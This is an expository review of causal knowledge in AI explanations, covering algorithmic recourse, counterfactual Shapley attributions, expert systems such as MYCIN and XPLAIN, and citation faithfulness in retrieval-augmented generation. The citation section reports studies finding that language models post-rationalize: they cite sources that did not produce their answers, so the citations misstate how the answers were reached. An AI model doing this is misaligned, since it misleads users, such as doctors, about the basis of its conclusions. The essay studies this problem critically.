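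Suppose a system approves anyone with a score of at least 1. Without a training course, people's scores are spread symmetrically around 0. In one possible world, taking the course adds 1 to a person's score. In another, it reverses the score's sign and then adds 1, so the people who would do best without the course do worst with it. Because of the symmetry, scores after the course have the same distribution in both worlds, and half of the people who take it are approved.

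In the first world, someone who scores 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it and succeed. In the second, the same person would still score 0.5 and fail. If each person's score is recorded only once, neither observing people nor randomly assigning them to the course would reveal which world they live in. Plečko and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data on the same people before and after they follow the advice.

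Circumstances can also change between one attempt and the next. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, a student skips office hours, scores 0 on an exam and needs 1 to pass. Attending office hours adds 1 point, so a student who attended before the second attempt would certainly pass if everything else stayed the same. But the score also depends on ability, stress and sleep, and only ability carries over to the next attempt. When stress and sleep vary, the student's chance of passing is one half.

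An action can also improve a system's prediction without improving the real outcome. A patient who takes a drug to raise their blood pressure may no longer trigger the sepsis alert, yet still have the infection. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) presents a method that models how a recommended action changes both the system's inputs and the real outcome. The method still requires someone to supply the causal model.

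### Does explainable AI need causal models?

Some researchers conclude that explanations of AI systems should always be based on causal models. Karimi (2026) goes furthest in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, claiming to prove that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for explainable AI.

The proof concerns six questions: what explains the data's distribution, what factors generated the data, how the AI model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a decision, and why that decision would have been different with a different input. Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches the true causal model, which contains an equation for every variable and the probabilities of all the background factors.

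According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone with this causal model can answer all six questions if the model has no loops or hidden common causes. This is plausible only if the model includes the AI system as well as the world. Someone could know everything that causes lung cancer without knowing which inputs a hospital's AI system uses.

The necessity theorem is that any causal model other than the true one gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi's proof assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of these questions. A right answer is defined as the true model's answer, so the theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption.

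The theorem also proves less than the slogan suggests. It doesn't show that we must know what causes cancer to explain why an AI system reported it. Someone with a mistaken causal model of the world might be wrong about how the data arose but right about everything the system does. For example, the two networks for smoking and lung cancer gave every patient the same result, although one had the causes backwards.

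Karimi partly recognizes this division. He assigns "Why are most successful applicants male?" to a causal model of the world, and questions about a system's internal workings to a causal model of the system. Questions about decisions are harder to classify. The bank's system is all one needs to find out whether the bank would have approved an application form with a higher income on it. But answering Karimi's own example, "How can I change my loan rejection?", also requires knowing what the applicant's actions would affect.

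He presents the true causal model as an ideal that researchers can approximate but will rarely reach. He also accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting biases or anomalies, and that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. The evidence on recourse supports this position better than the stronger one his title implies.

### Explanation as causal history

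Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, start from the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. They note that data almost never determine a complete causal model, and that even a complete model's equations would often be too complicated to serve as an explanation. They therefore try to summarize the causes of one event at a time.

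Their summary is a new version of Shapley values. For a set of variables Z and an outcome Y, they first calculate

effect of Z = the average of (actual Y − Y if Z had taken typical values)

They then divide the effects among the individual variables, as other Shapley methods do. Unlike causal Shapley values, they use everything known about the particular case to work out what its unobserved background factors might have been.

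In one test, they explained models that predict whether a person in a photograph has an open mouth. Smiling often opens the mouth, so a smile can affect the output even if the model doesn't use the smile itself. They trained one model on data weighted to remove the correlation between smiling and open mouths, then gave it a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. They assumed that a smile can open a mouth but never close one, so the smile could not have affected this output. Two earlier kinds of Shapley value still attributed part of the output to the smile, while theirs attributed an amount indistinguishable from zero.

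They also proved that their method has three properties they consider desirable:

- It gives no credit to a variable that could not have affected the outcome.
- It almost always gives some credit to a variable if any method with the first property would.
- It gives more credit to unusual causes, so that lightning counts for more than oxygen in explaining a forest fire.

These results support the method but do not prove that every good explanation must describe causal history. The researchers' assumptions about smiling also determined the right answer for the Gosling photograph, so the test could not show whether those assumptions were true.

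The causal history of a model's output includes events from before the model received its input. If Gosling's smile had opened his mouth, an explanation based on this history would credit the smile, even though the model responds only to mouths. The explanation would correctly describe how the output came about, but a reader could easily conclude that the model responds to smiles. Causal Shapley values credited the postcode, which the model ignored, for the same reason. An explanation of this kind needs to separate what happened in the world from what happened in the model.

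### Two kinds of counterfactual

*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counterfactuals about predictions from counterfactuals about the world. Researchers in causal inference, who study the effects of actions, choose the "if" part of a counterfactual and estimate the "then" part. Researchers in explainable AI usually choose the "then", such as an approved loan, and search for an "if" that would produce it.

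| | Causal inference | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Outcomes in the world | A model's predictions |
| What researchers look for | The difference an action makes | A change to the input that alters the prediction |
| Usual scale | The average for a group | One case |
| Main assumptions | How the data arose | The model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input |
| How researchers judge the result | Margins of error and robustness checks | Whether the change is small and realistic |

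In hiring, for example, researchers can use causal inference to study whether race affects an applicant's chance of getting an interview. A counterfactual explanation for one applicant might instead be that the model would have predicted an invitation if their résumé had mentioned Python and AI. This does not mean that learning Python would get them an interview, let alone make them better at the job.

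Shmueli and colleagues classify the relationships in explainable AI as correlations, but also write that counterfactual explanations describe what causes a model to make a prediction. The two statements are compatible because mentioning Python causes the model to change its prediction, but the model may have learned to respond to the word from a correlation in its training data.

Their comparison is conceptual, so it doesn't show that people can distinguish the two kinds in practice, and Tešić and Hahn's participants often didn't. Shmueli and colleagues also don't want to keep the fields separate. If an explanation shows that a woman would have received a loan had she been a man, researchers can investigate the social causes of the pattern the model learned. Causal models can also help make explanations useful to people who want to act on them.

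The two kinds of claim also require different evidence. Anyone with access to the salary system could check in seconds whether adding an office plant to Tom's details changes its prediction, but nobody can observe Tom's actual salary both with and without the plant. To learn whether plants raise salaries, researchers would have to give plants to some employees and not to others, and they would learn the average effect for the group, not the effect on Tom's salary.

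## Should an explanation add causal knowledge the system did not use?

A faithful explanation of a diagnosis may include nothing about how the disease develops, because the system may have reached its conclusion without that knowledge. Researchers have argued over whether to add it anyway since the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were programs that applied rules obtained from human specialists.

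### How MYCIN explained itself

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended drugs. One of its rules was that if an organism is round and gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory stain), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gave this evidence a strength of 0.8, where 1 means certainty.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN kept a record of each goal it pursued and each rule it tried. The doctor could respond to any of its questions by typing "WHY". When the doctor did this after being asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. The organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative and able to live with or without oxygen, so an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence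 for a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. A second "WHY" brought up the next goal, which was to identify the exact organism. The doctor could also type "HOW" to see how MYCIN had established a fact. For the result of the gram stain, it printed "You said so", meaning that the doctor had entered the result.

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it ran. They also implied counterfactuals that anyone could check. For example, this rule would not apply to an infection caught in hospital. But MYCIN could not explain why any of its rules was right.

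### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and soon got stuck on a rule about an antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He understood every word but not why the rule was correct. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. In a young child, tetracycline builds up in the growing bones.
2. This permanently discolors the teeth.
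3. Discolored teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
4. Doctors should therefore not give the drug to young children.

MYCIN's tetracycline rule contained only the child's age and the instruction to withhold the drug. The rule worked without the causal steps between them because those steps are the same for every child. If researchers had discovered that tetracycline was harmless to teeth, MYCIN would have kept advising against it for children until someone edited the rule.

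The gap became a practical problem when Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) identified three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN could not explain. He illustrated them with a rule that links steroid treatment to unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, such as *E. coli*.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Example for the steroid rule |
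|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The order in which to pursue goals and possibilities | Look for facts that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structure | The categories that organize the subject | Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defenses |
| Support | The justification for a rule | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

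The rule writers had built some of the strategy into MYCIN through the order of the conditions in each rule, so stating that strategy would make an explanation of MYCIN's behavior more complete. Stating the support would add something MYCIN had not used, because the support was not in the program.

Not every rule needs a causal justification. Some of MYCIN's rules relied on definitions, on the identifying properties of a type of bacterium, or on everyday facts, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. Clancey thought that stating what kind of rule it was gave a reasonable explanation in those cases. Causal rules required much more explanation, whether they went from a symptom back to a disease or from an earlier problem to a disease it might cause.

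He wanted the justifications mainly because students need them to understand and remember rules, but he also noted that experts use them to decide when to break a rule. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only suitable drug available. A doctor who knows that the drug's danger is discolored teeth may well prescribe it. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

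When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. He concluded that they were not reporting steps they had consciously followed. Even human experts may therefore give justifications they did not use when applying the rules.

A rule can also work when its causal justification is false, so its success does not show that the justification is true. For years, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research discredited this account, but the sign remained useful.

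In 1993, Clancey revisited this work in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He had originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a "design rationale", an account of why people built the system as they did and what was wrong with earlier versions. He thought people could give any number of rationalizations for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances of its use. If he were starting again, he would challenge students to find new cases where MYCIN failed and explain why, which would teach them about the program's limits as well as about medicine.

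### Building the program from its justification

William Swartout faced the same problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis. This drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program's explanations were translations of its code. For example, its explanation of how it checked for high calcium was that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75.

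In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked a different kind of question, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program worked without this information, just as a person can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

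He could have written such answers in advance and attached them to the relevant parts of the program. But as Swartout (1981) pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, programmers can change the code without changing the text, so the two may stop matching.

His alternative was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program itself. It started from a causal model of the subject and a set of general principles about treatment. The causal model included the fact that digitalis can make the wrong parts of the heart set its rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium and high calcium can do the same. XPLAIN used these facts in four steps:

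1. It took on the goal of anticipating digitalis poisoning.
2. It found a principle for this goal: if some condition can cause the same danger as the drug, check for the condition and reduce the dose if the patient has it.
3. It searched the causal model for conditions that fit, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote code to check for each.
4. It recorded which facts and which principle had led to each piece of code.

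When a doctor asked why the finished program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN looked up this record. It explained that low potassium and digitalis both disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, so the program lowers the digitalis dose if potassium is low.

The finished program did not need the causal model to calculate a dose, but its behavior still depended on that model. If someone had deleted the effect of calcium from the model and run XPLAIN again, the new program would not have checked calcium. The causal explanation therefore faithfully described why the program contained that check. The explanation could still be wrong about the heart, but the same error would then affect the dose, so a doctor who noticed the mistake in the explanation would have found a fault in the program.

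*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) says that users should be able to question a system's methods because its rules of thumb may fail in unusual cases. Swartout's approach, which derives the system from stated causes and principles, meets this need well but takes developers a lot of work. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) reports that developers had been slow to adopt a later framework of this type, which required them to write down abstract knowledge that their systems did not need for solving problems. The approach is even harder to apply to most current AI models, because developers do not build them this way.

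### Explanations from a separate source

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than its users, because those explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps. They therefore had a separate process construct the explanation.

Lacave and Díez (2004) describe a prototype called REX in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*. The expert system first solves the problem and passes on clues about its reasoning. A filter chooses which clues to use. Another component searches its own body of knowledge for concepts that justify them, and a final component turns the result into English. Barzilay and colleagues describe the outcome as a causal chain from the facts of the case to a conclusion the expert system has already reached.

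In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) distinguished the "line of reasoning" that a system follows from the "line of explanation" that a user receives. If the system's method is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute one that is easier to understand. Wick defended this by comparing it with how human experts explain their work. They forget many details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. He suggested that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be one reason human explanations are so good.

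This approach conflicts with the fidelity requirement, which Moore and Paris (1991) credit to Swartout in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. An explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to deserve trust. They concluded that the text must come directly from the knowledge sources the system used to solve the problem. XPLAIN came close to this standard because the program and its justifications had a common origin. An explanation that substitutes a simpler method does not meet the standard.

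How faithful REX's explanations are depends on how much information its filter lets through. If many clues get through, the explanation has to fit much of what the system did. If only the facts of the case and the conclusion get through, any two systems that reach the same conclusion from the same facts will get the same explanation, even if one reasoned well and the other badly.

But an explanation can be unfaithful even when it draws on the same knowledge as the system. Suppose MYCIN had two rules that could identify the same organism and applied only one. An explanation that cited the other rule would misreport how MYCIN identified the organism.

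Barzilay and colleagues looked for a compromise in a program that recommends computer security measures. They added a second description of the subject, designed for communication, which the program filled in as it reasoned. The program could then explain that a measure prevents illegal logins, which could let an intruder access and alter a database. It did not need a separate process to find a new route to the conclusion. But the program did not use the second description in its reasoning, so the designers still had to make sure that the description matched the reasoning.

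### Citations that come after the answer

The same dispute has come up again over AI systems that cite literature. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for documents related to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. A reader will probably assume that the answer came from the cited documents.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if it is correct and the document also had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that gives this fact. The reader sees the same text whether or not the citation is faithful. It is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model instead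 produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls "post-rationalization".

Some systems write the whole answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Wallat and colleagues describe the resulting citations as unfaithful by design. When a model cites documents as it writes, its citations may or may not be faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested this with a strategy similar to one that earlier researchers used on chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

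In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated this kind of test with an added control. They compared a language model with three search agents that developers had built by training that model further, with rewards for correct answers. They found post-rationalization in all four sets of questions they used. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. Despite the extra training, the agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and one was slightly worse.

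One in seven is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, but 57% was their highest rate, not an average. The added control and the choice of models may also have contributed to the difference, so neither figure is a general rate for AI citations. The comparison between the agents and the original model is more informative because the agents started from that model. It suggests that rewarding a system for being right does not teach it to cite what it used.

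To measure faithfulness directly, one can remove the cited document. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this:

score = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

Suppose a model gives a hospital's visiting hours with probability 0.95 when it has the hospital's leaflet and 0.05 when it does not. The leaflet's score is the difference, 0.90. If the model answers "Berlin" with probability 0.99 when it has a document and 0.98 when it does not, the document scores 0.01.

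The low score shows that the answer did not depend on the document, but the model may still have used it. It could have copied "Berlin" from the document and fallen back on its memory only when the document was missing. This would be preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it used a source. The paper traces citations to particular internal components and reports that intervening on them significantly improved citation accuracy. But it also distinguishes accuracy from faithfulness, so a more accurate citation is not necessarily a more faithful one.

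A post-rationalized citation can still be useful. Someone who wants to check that Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a reliable document that confirms it, regardless of where the model got the answer. The citation misleads only someone who treats it as a record of how the model reached its answer. In medicine, many people would treat it that way, because a diagnosis with five journal articles attached looks like the result of reading them.

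### The argument for adding causes

The case for including causal knowledge that the system did not use has four premises:

1. People who receive a conclusion have to decide whether to accept it and what to do about it.
2. To decide well, they need to know what makes the conclusion likely to be true and what their actions would lead to.
3. A faithful account of the system's own reasons often does not tell them this.
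4. Knowledge of causes in the subject matter does.

In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) proposes judging an explanation by whether its user can act on the system's conclusion or refute it, which supports the first two premises. MYCIN and the digitalis program are good evidence for the third, because both could report their steps accurately without giving doctors the reasons for those steps.

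The fourth premise is strong when people have to act. The doctor treating the seven-year-old needs to know what tetracycline does to teeth, and a loan applicant needs to know what else a raise would change.

The case for adding causal knowledge is weaker when people have to judge whether the conclusion is true. The invented X-ray system reports cancer in 135 of every 1,000 smokers, and 90 of those 135 have the disease. Because all 135 patients smoke, the system could add an account of how smoke damages lung cells to every report. A doctor who reads this account should still put the chance of cancer at about 67%. The account is true in general, but it is not evidence that this patient has cancer, because the report would have included it even if the patient were healthy.

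Now suppose a separate component looks in each patient's record for other effects that lung cancer should have had, and adds a causal account only if it finds them. If it finds them in 81 of the 90 patients with cancer and 9 of the 45 without, a patient whose report includes the account has a chance of

81 / (81 + 9) = 90%

The added material now deserves some weight because whether it appears depends on whether the patient is ill. But it is a second opinion on the diagnosis, not an account of how the system reached it. Wick suggested a similar benefit, that trying to justify a rule a system had learned from experience might expose exceptions the system had missed.

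Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that the explanation has to include the causal knowledge, because a doctor could find it in a textbook. This reply is weaker for patients, who may not know what to look up.

### The argument against

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. People take an explanation of a conclusion to describe how the system reached it.
2. They trust the system more when the reasons in the explanation are good.
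3. Causal knowledge that the system did not use would look just as good if the system had a bad reason.
4. Trust in a system should depend on how good its actual reasons are.

If these are true, adding such knowledge can hide bad reasons and earn the system trust it doesn't deserve.

The third premise is the strongest. DeGrave and colleagues tested COVID-19 models that responded partly to markers technicians had placed on the X-rays. Suppose a hospital had accompanied each positive result with a well-sourced account of how the virus damages the lungs. The account would have been accurate, but it would have been the same whether a model had responded to the lungs or to a marker, and doctors would have had less reason to suspect the marker.

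The first two premises have less direct evidence. Tešić and Hahn found that people drew conclusions about the world from statements about a model, but the worry here is that people will draw conclusions about the model from statements about the world. People plausibly confuse the two in both directions, but the salary experiments did not test this. Southwick does warn that an explanation may make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

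One possible reply, based on Wick's comparison with human experts, is that if we accept a doctor's reconstructed reasons, we should also accept a system's. But a doctor who cannot find a good justification may reconsider the diagnosis. The simplest reconstructive systems fix the conclusion before they search for a justification, so a failed search does not change it. The reply is more convincing for another kind of system Wick envisaged, in which the explanation could alter the reasoning.

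### Does a label solve the problem?

One response is to include the causal knowledge but label it as something the system did not use. Three explanations of the same cancer report show what this changes:

- "The system reported cancer because smoke has damaged the cells in your lungs." This is unfaithful, because the system had no information about lung cells.
- "The system reported cancer because you smoke and your X-ray is abnormal. Medical research has also found that smoke damages lung cells, but the system did not use this." This is faithful, and it includes the same medical fact.
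- "The system reported cancer. Medical research has found that smoke damages lung cells, but the system did not use this." Nothing here is false, but the patient still doesn't know why the system reported cancer.

A label therefore answers the objection that the added reasons are unfaithful, because it removes the false claim about the system. Only a faithful account of the system's actual reasons can reveal a bad one, though, so a label can supplement such an account but not replace it.

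Whether a label also prevents undeserved trust depends on how people respond to it. The note in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment worked, which is encouraging, but it warned people not to treat a model's reasons as causes in the world. A label on medical literature would have to prevent the opposite mistake, treating causes in the world as the model's reasons. An impressive list of articles may also be harder to discount than a statement about office plants.

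A label such as "the system did not use these articles" also does not correct for one-sided selection. A component that searches only for supporting articles will often find some, even for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor cannot learn from the label that the component never searched for articles against the diagnosis.

A label saying that the system did not use a piece of causal knowledge must also be true. Anyone could confirm that MYCIN contained nothing about teeth. A language model may have learned about smoke and lung cells from millions of documents, so developers need to test whether it used that knowledge. Labeling is easier for systems that search for sources only after writing the answer. Their citations are unfaithful if readers take them as the origin of the answer, but developers can truthfully label every one as found afterwards. When a model cites sources as it writes, developers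 can't confidently label a source as used or unused until they have tested whether it affected the answer.

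## When is causal information worth including, and how should it be marked?

Medical researchers know far more about lung cancer than most readers want in a diagnosis, so even a carefully labeled explanation has to leave most of it out. Researchers have proposed choosing what to include based on the reader's expertise, what they already know, and what they have to decide.

### The reader's expertise

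For serious *Pseudomonas* infections, MYCIN recommended combining carbenicillin with a second antibiotic. Its rule left out the fact that the two drugs work better together, which experts know but a novice would need to be told. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a prototype from the early 1980s that uses a network of causes and effects to fill such gaps and adjusts the detail to the user.

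The network's builders rate each concept for complexity and importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. When a user asks how one thing causes another, the program finds the chain of causes between them and applies four rules:

- It always mentions both ends of the chain.
- It mentions a step in between if the step's complexity is at least equal to the user's expertise and at most 2 points higher. Simpler steps would be obvious, and more complex ones could be confusing.
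- It also mentions any step whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's expertise.
- If it skips a step, it joins the steps on either side. For a chain from A to B to C, it might state only that A leads to C.

Users who want more detail can raise the upper limit on complexity by 2 points at a time.

One example explains how hyperparathyroidism, overactivity of the glands that control blood calcium, causes kidney stones. Osteoclasts are cells that break down bone, and cyclic AMP is a signaling molecule.

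| Step | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Raised cyclic AMP | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts | 8 | 1 | | | Shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | Shown | Shown |
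| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

A user with an expertise of 3 learns only that the overactive glands raise blood calcium, which causes kidney stones. For a user with an expertise of 6, high blood calcium is too simple to include for its complexity, but the explanation still includes it because its importance is 8.

The two ratings are separate because complex details matter in some diseases but not in others. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of biochemistry, which people can ignore when learning about hormone disorders but not when learning about sugar storage diseases.

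The rules can still give odd results. At an expertise of 7, high blood calcium no longer qualifies by importance either, so the explanation would skip from osteoclasts to calcium in the urine. A specialist could fill the gap, but the program would omit the intermediate step with the highest importance rating.

Joining steps can also produce a false statement, because A can affect B and B can affect C without A making any difference to C. The kidney example leaves out that the same overactive glands also make the kidneys retain calcium, which tends to lower calcium in the urine. Whether the glands raise urinary calcium overall depends on which effect is stronger, and a reader of the shortened chain would not know that there are two effects.

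Wallis and Shortliffe report no test of the prototype on doctors or patients. A more basic problem is that expertise measures how much detail people can follow but is a poor guide to what they want to find out.

### What the listener already knows

Two people with the same expertise can lack different facts. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who knows only about the job needs to be told that asbestos causes the disease.

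Their definition of explanation builds on their definition of an actual cause. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible, where a situation consists of a causal model and the background facts. An explanation of φ then has two parts:

(ψ, X = x)

Here X = x is a fact about the case, and ψ is causal information, such as "prayers do not cause fires". The pair explains φ to a particular listener if it meets four conditions:

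1. The listener is already certain that φ is true.
2. In every situation the listener considers possible that fits both parts, X = x is a cause of φ.
3. Neither part contains more than it needs to.
4. The listener does not already know whether X = x is true.

They apply this to paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. The example was a problem for theories like Hempel's, because paresis is not expected even in someone with syphilis. In Halpern and Pearl's causal model, a patient develops paresis if they have both syphilis and an unexplained disposition to paresis.

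A doctor who knows this model and hears that a patient has paresis can work out that the patient has both syphilis and the disposition, so there is nothing left to explain. A relative who does not know what causes paresis needs both parts of an explanation: that paresis develops from syphilis in people with a certain disposition, and that this patient has syphilis.

Causal information therefore belongs in an explanation when the listener is unsure of the causal model. The definition also excludes facts that are only evidence, so a falling barometer would not explain rain.

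But the fourth condition is too strict. If a listener already knows about Mr. Johansson's job and lacks only the information about asbestos, there is no new fact to put in the second part. Read literally, the definition rules out the explanation that the example was meant to illustrate.

### What the listener has to decide

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) make the same objection in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, using the example of a house fire. Bob knows that a neighbor's house burned down. He also knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but not which of these caused the fire. "Because the roof was thatched" seems an excellent answer, even though he already knows that it was.

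On their account, an explanation only has to cite an actual cause of something that happened. How good it is depends on how much it helps the listener:

goodness = the listener's expected result with the explanation − the expected result without it

Suppose Bob's own roof is thatched and he is deciding whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the roof alone caused the fire, the drought alone caused it, both were needed, or either would have been enough. Replacing his roof scores 0. Keeping it scores 1 if thatch was not a cause of the fire and −1 if it was. In fact, both were needed, so his friend Alice can truthfully cite either one.

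Each answer rules out one of Bob's four possibilities. If Alice cites the roof, he can rule out the drought alone. Thatch is a cause in all three remaining possibilities, so he expects a score of −1 for keeping his roof. If she cites the drought, he can rule out the roof alone, and his expected score is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33.

The account assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. In one simple version, if v is the expected score for keeping the roof, then

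P(Bob replaces his roof) = 1 / (1 + eᵛ)

| What Alice cites | Expected score for keeping the roof | Chance that Bob replaces it | Bob's actual score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.50 | 62% | −0.38 |
| The roof | −1.00 | 73% | −0.27 |
| The drought | −0.33 | 58% | −0.42 |

Citing the roof improves Bob's average score by 0.11. Citing the drought lowers it by 0.04, even though the drought was a real cause and the answer ruled out just as many possibilities. (If Bob always chose the better option, he would replace his roof whatever Alice said, and neither answer would help.)

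These figures assume that Bob takes the answer literally. In the full account, listeners also consider why the speaker chose that answer. For example, suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross, and remembers that he also forgot Charlie's birthday. If Alice tells Bob that Charlie is cross "because you were late", she cites a cause Bob already knew about, but he can infer that the birthday is not the problem, since she would have mentioned it.

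Harding and colleagues' account differs most from Halpern and Pearl's definition in treating novelty and brevity as qualities that usually make an explanation more useful, rather than as conditions something must meet to be an explanation at all. A longer explanation can be better. If two roommates have been stealing Bob's milk, he needs both names so that he can talk to each of them.

The account fits the way people explain the same event differently. In an old example about a fatal road accident, a doctor cites bleeding, a lawyer cites the driver's negligence, and a carriage-builder cites a faulty brake. Harding and colleagues argue that all three draw on the same causal model, and each describes the part their audience can use.

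It also assumes that the speaker wants to help, which may not be true of a lender, and has some idea of what the listener needs.

### "Causes" and "is evidence that"

An explanation's wording has to show readers which facts are causes and which are only evidence. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) presents software that does this automatically. The software follows the paths through a Bayesian network from the observed facts to the conclusion. It writes "causes" for a step in the direction of an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against one.

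One example uses a small demonstration network about lung disease. The patient has an abnormal X-ray and bronchitis but not tuberculosis, and the question is whether the patient has lung cancer. The software produces two arguments:

- The abnormal X-ray is evidence that the patient has a lung disease. Together with the absence of tuberculosis, this is evidence that the patient has lung cancer. The software describes both steps as strong.
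- Bronchitis is evidence that the patient smokes (a moderate step). Smoking causes lung cancer (a weak step).

The strength of an argument is the logarithm of the ratio by which it favors the conclusion over the alternative. The X-ray argument favors cancer by 0.9515 to 0.0485, so its strength is log(0.9515 / 0.0485) ≈ 2.98.

The two verbs distinguish X-rays from smoking, whereas "because" covers both. But the software's exact wording, "That the patient smokes causes that the patient has lung cancer", sounds like a finding about the patient, although nobody has observed the patient smoking or confirmed the cancer.

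*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version, which states instead that a conclusion becomes more likely. This is more cautious, but it creates a new ambiguity, because the sentence could be about the calculation or about the patient's body. An abnormal X-ray also causes the calculated probability of cancer to rise, so "causes" would be right in both directions if the sentence is about the calculation. The two verbs differ only if it is about the patient's body.

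The software also writes "causes" where no causation is involved. The network has a variable for having either tuberculosis or lung cancer, which the software calls a lung disease. An arrow runs from lung cancer to this variable, so the software writes that lung cancer causes a lung disease, when lung cancer is itself a lung disease. Wallis and Shortliffe had avoided this by labeling such links "definitional". They also had an "associational" label for facts that go together when nobody knows whether one causes the other.

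The most serious problem is that the arrows may not represent causes. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín note in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* that when software learns a network from data, people often read its arrows only as signs of statistical dependence. The absurd version of the smoking network, with the arrow running from lung cancer to smoking, gives the same results, but Sevilla's method would explain that lung cancer causes the patient to smoke. Someone therefore has to check each causal claim against evidence from outside the network.

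Wallis and Shortliffe offer a better way to explain a step from effect to cause. In one of their examples, doctors infer that a fetus's red blood cells are breaking down because the fluid around it contains a raised level of bilirubin, a product of that breakdown. The program first explains the mechanism from cause to effect, describing how bilirubin passes from the fetus's blood into the fluid. It then warns that the inference back to the cause is less certain, because the mother's blood can also raise the bilirubin level if an injury or an earlier test has let it into the fluid. Readers learn how the disease produces the sign and what else they should rule out.

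### What user studies have tested

Sevilla and colleagues compared their explanations with a plain statement of how the probabilities had changed and with an older method that sorts the evidence by whether it supports the conclusion. They used the lung disease network, but their 25 participants worked in computer science and engineering, not medicine. They excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

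On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the new explanations 4.1 for helping them understand how and why the probabilities had changed, compared with 3.24 for the plain statement and 3.15 for the older method. The new explanations were not significantly easier to follow than the plain statement. Because the whole explanation differed between methods, the results do not show whether the choice between "causes" and "is evidence that" mattered.

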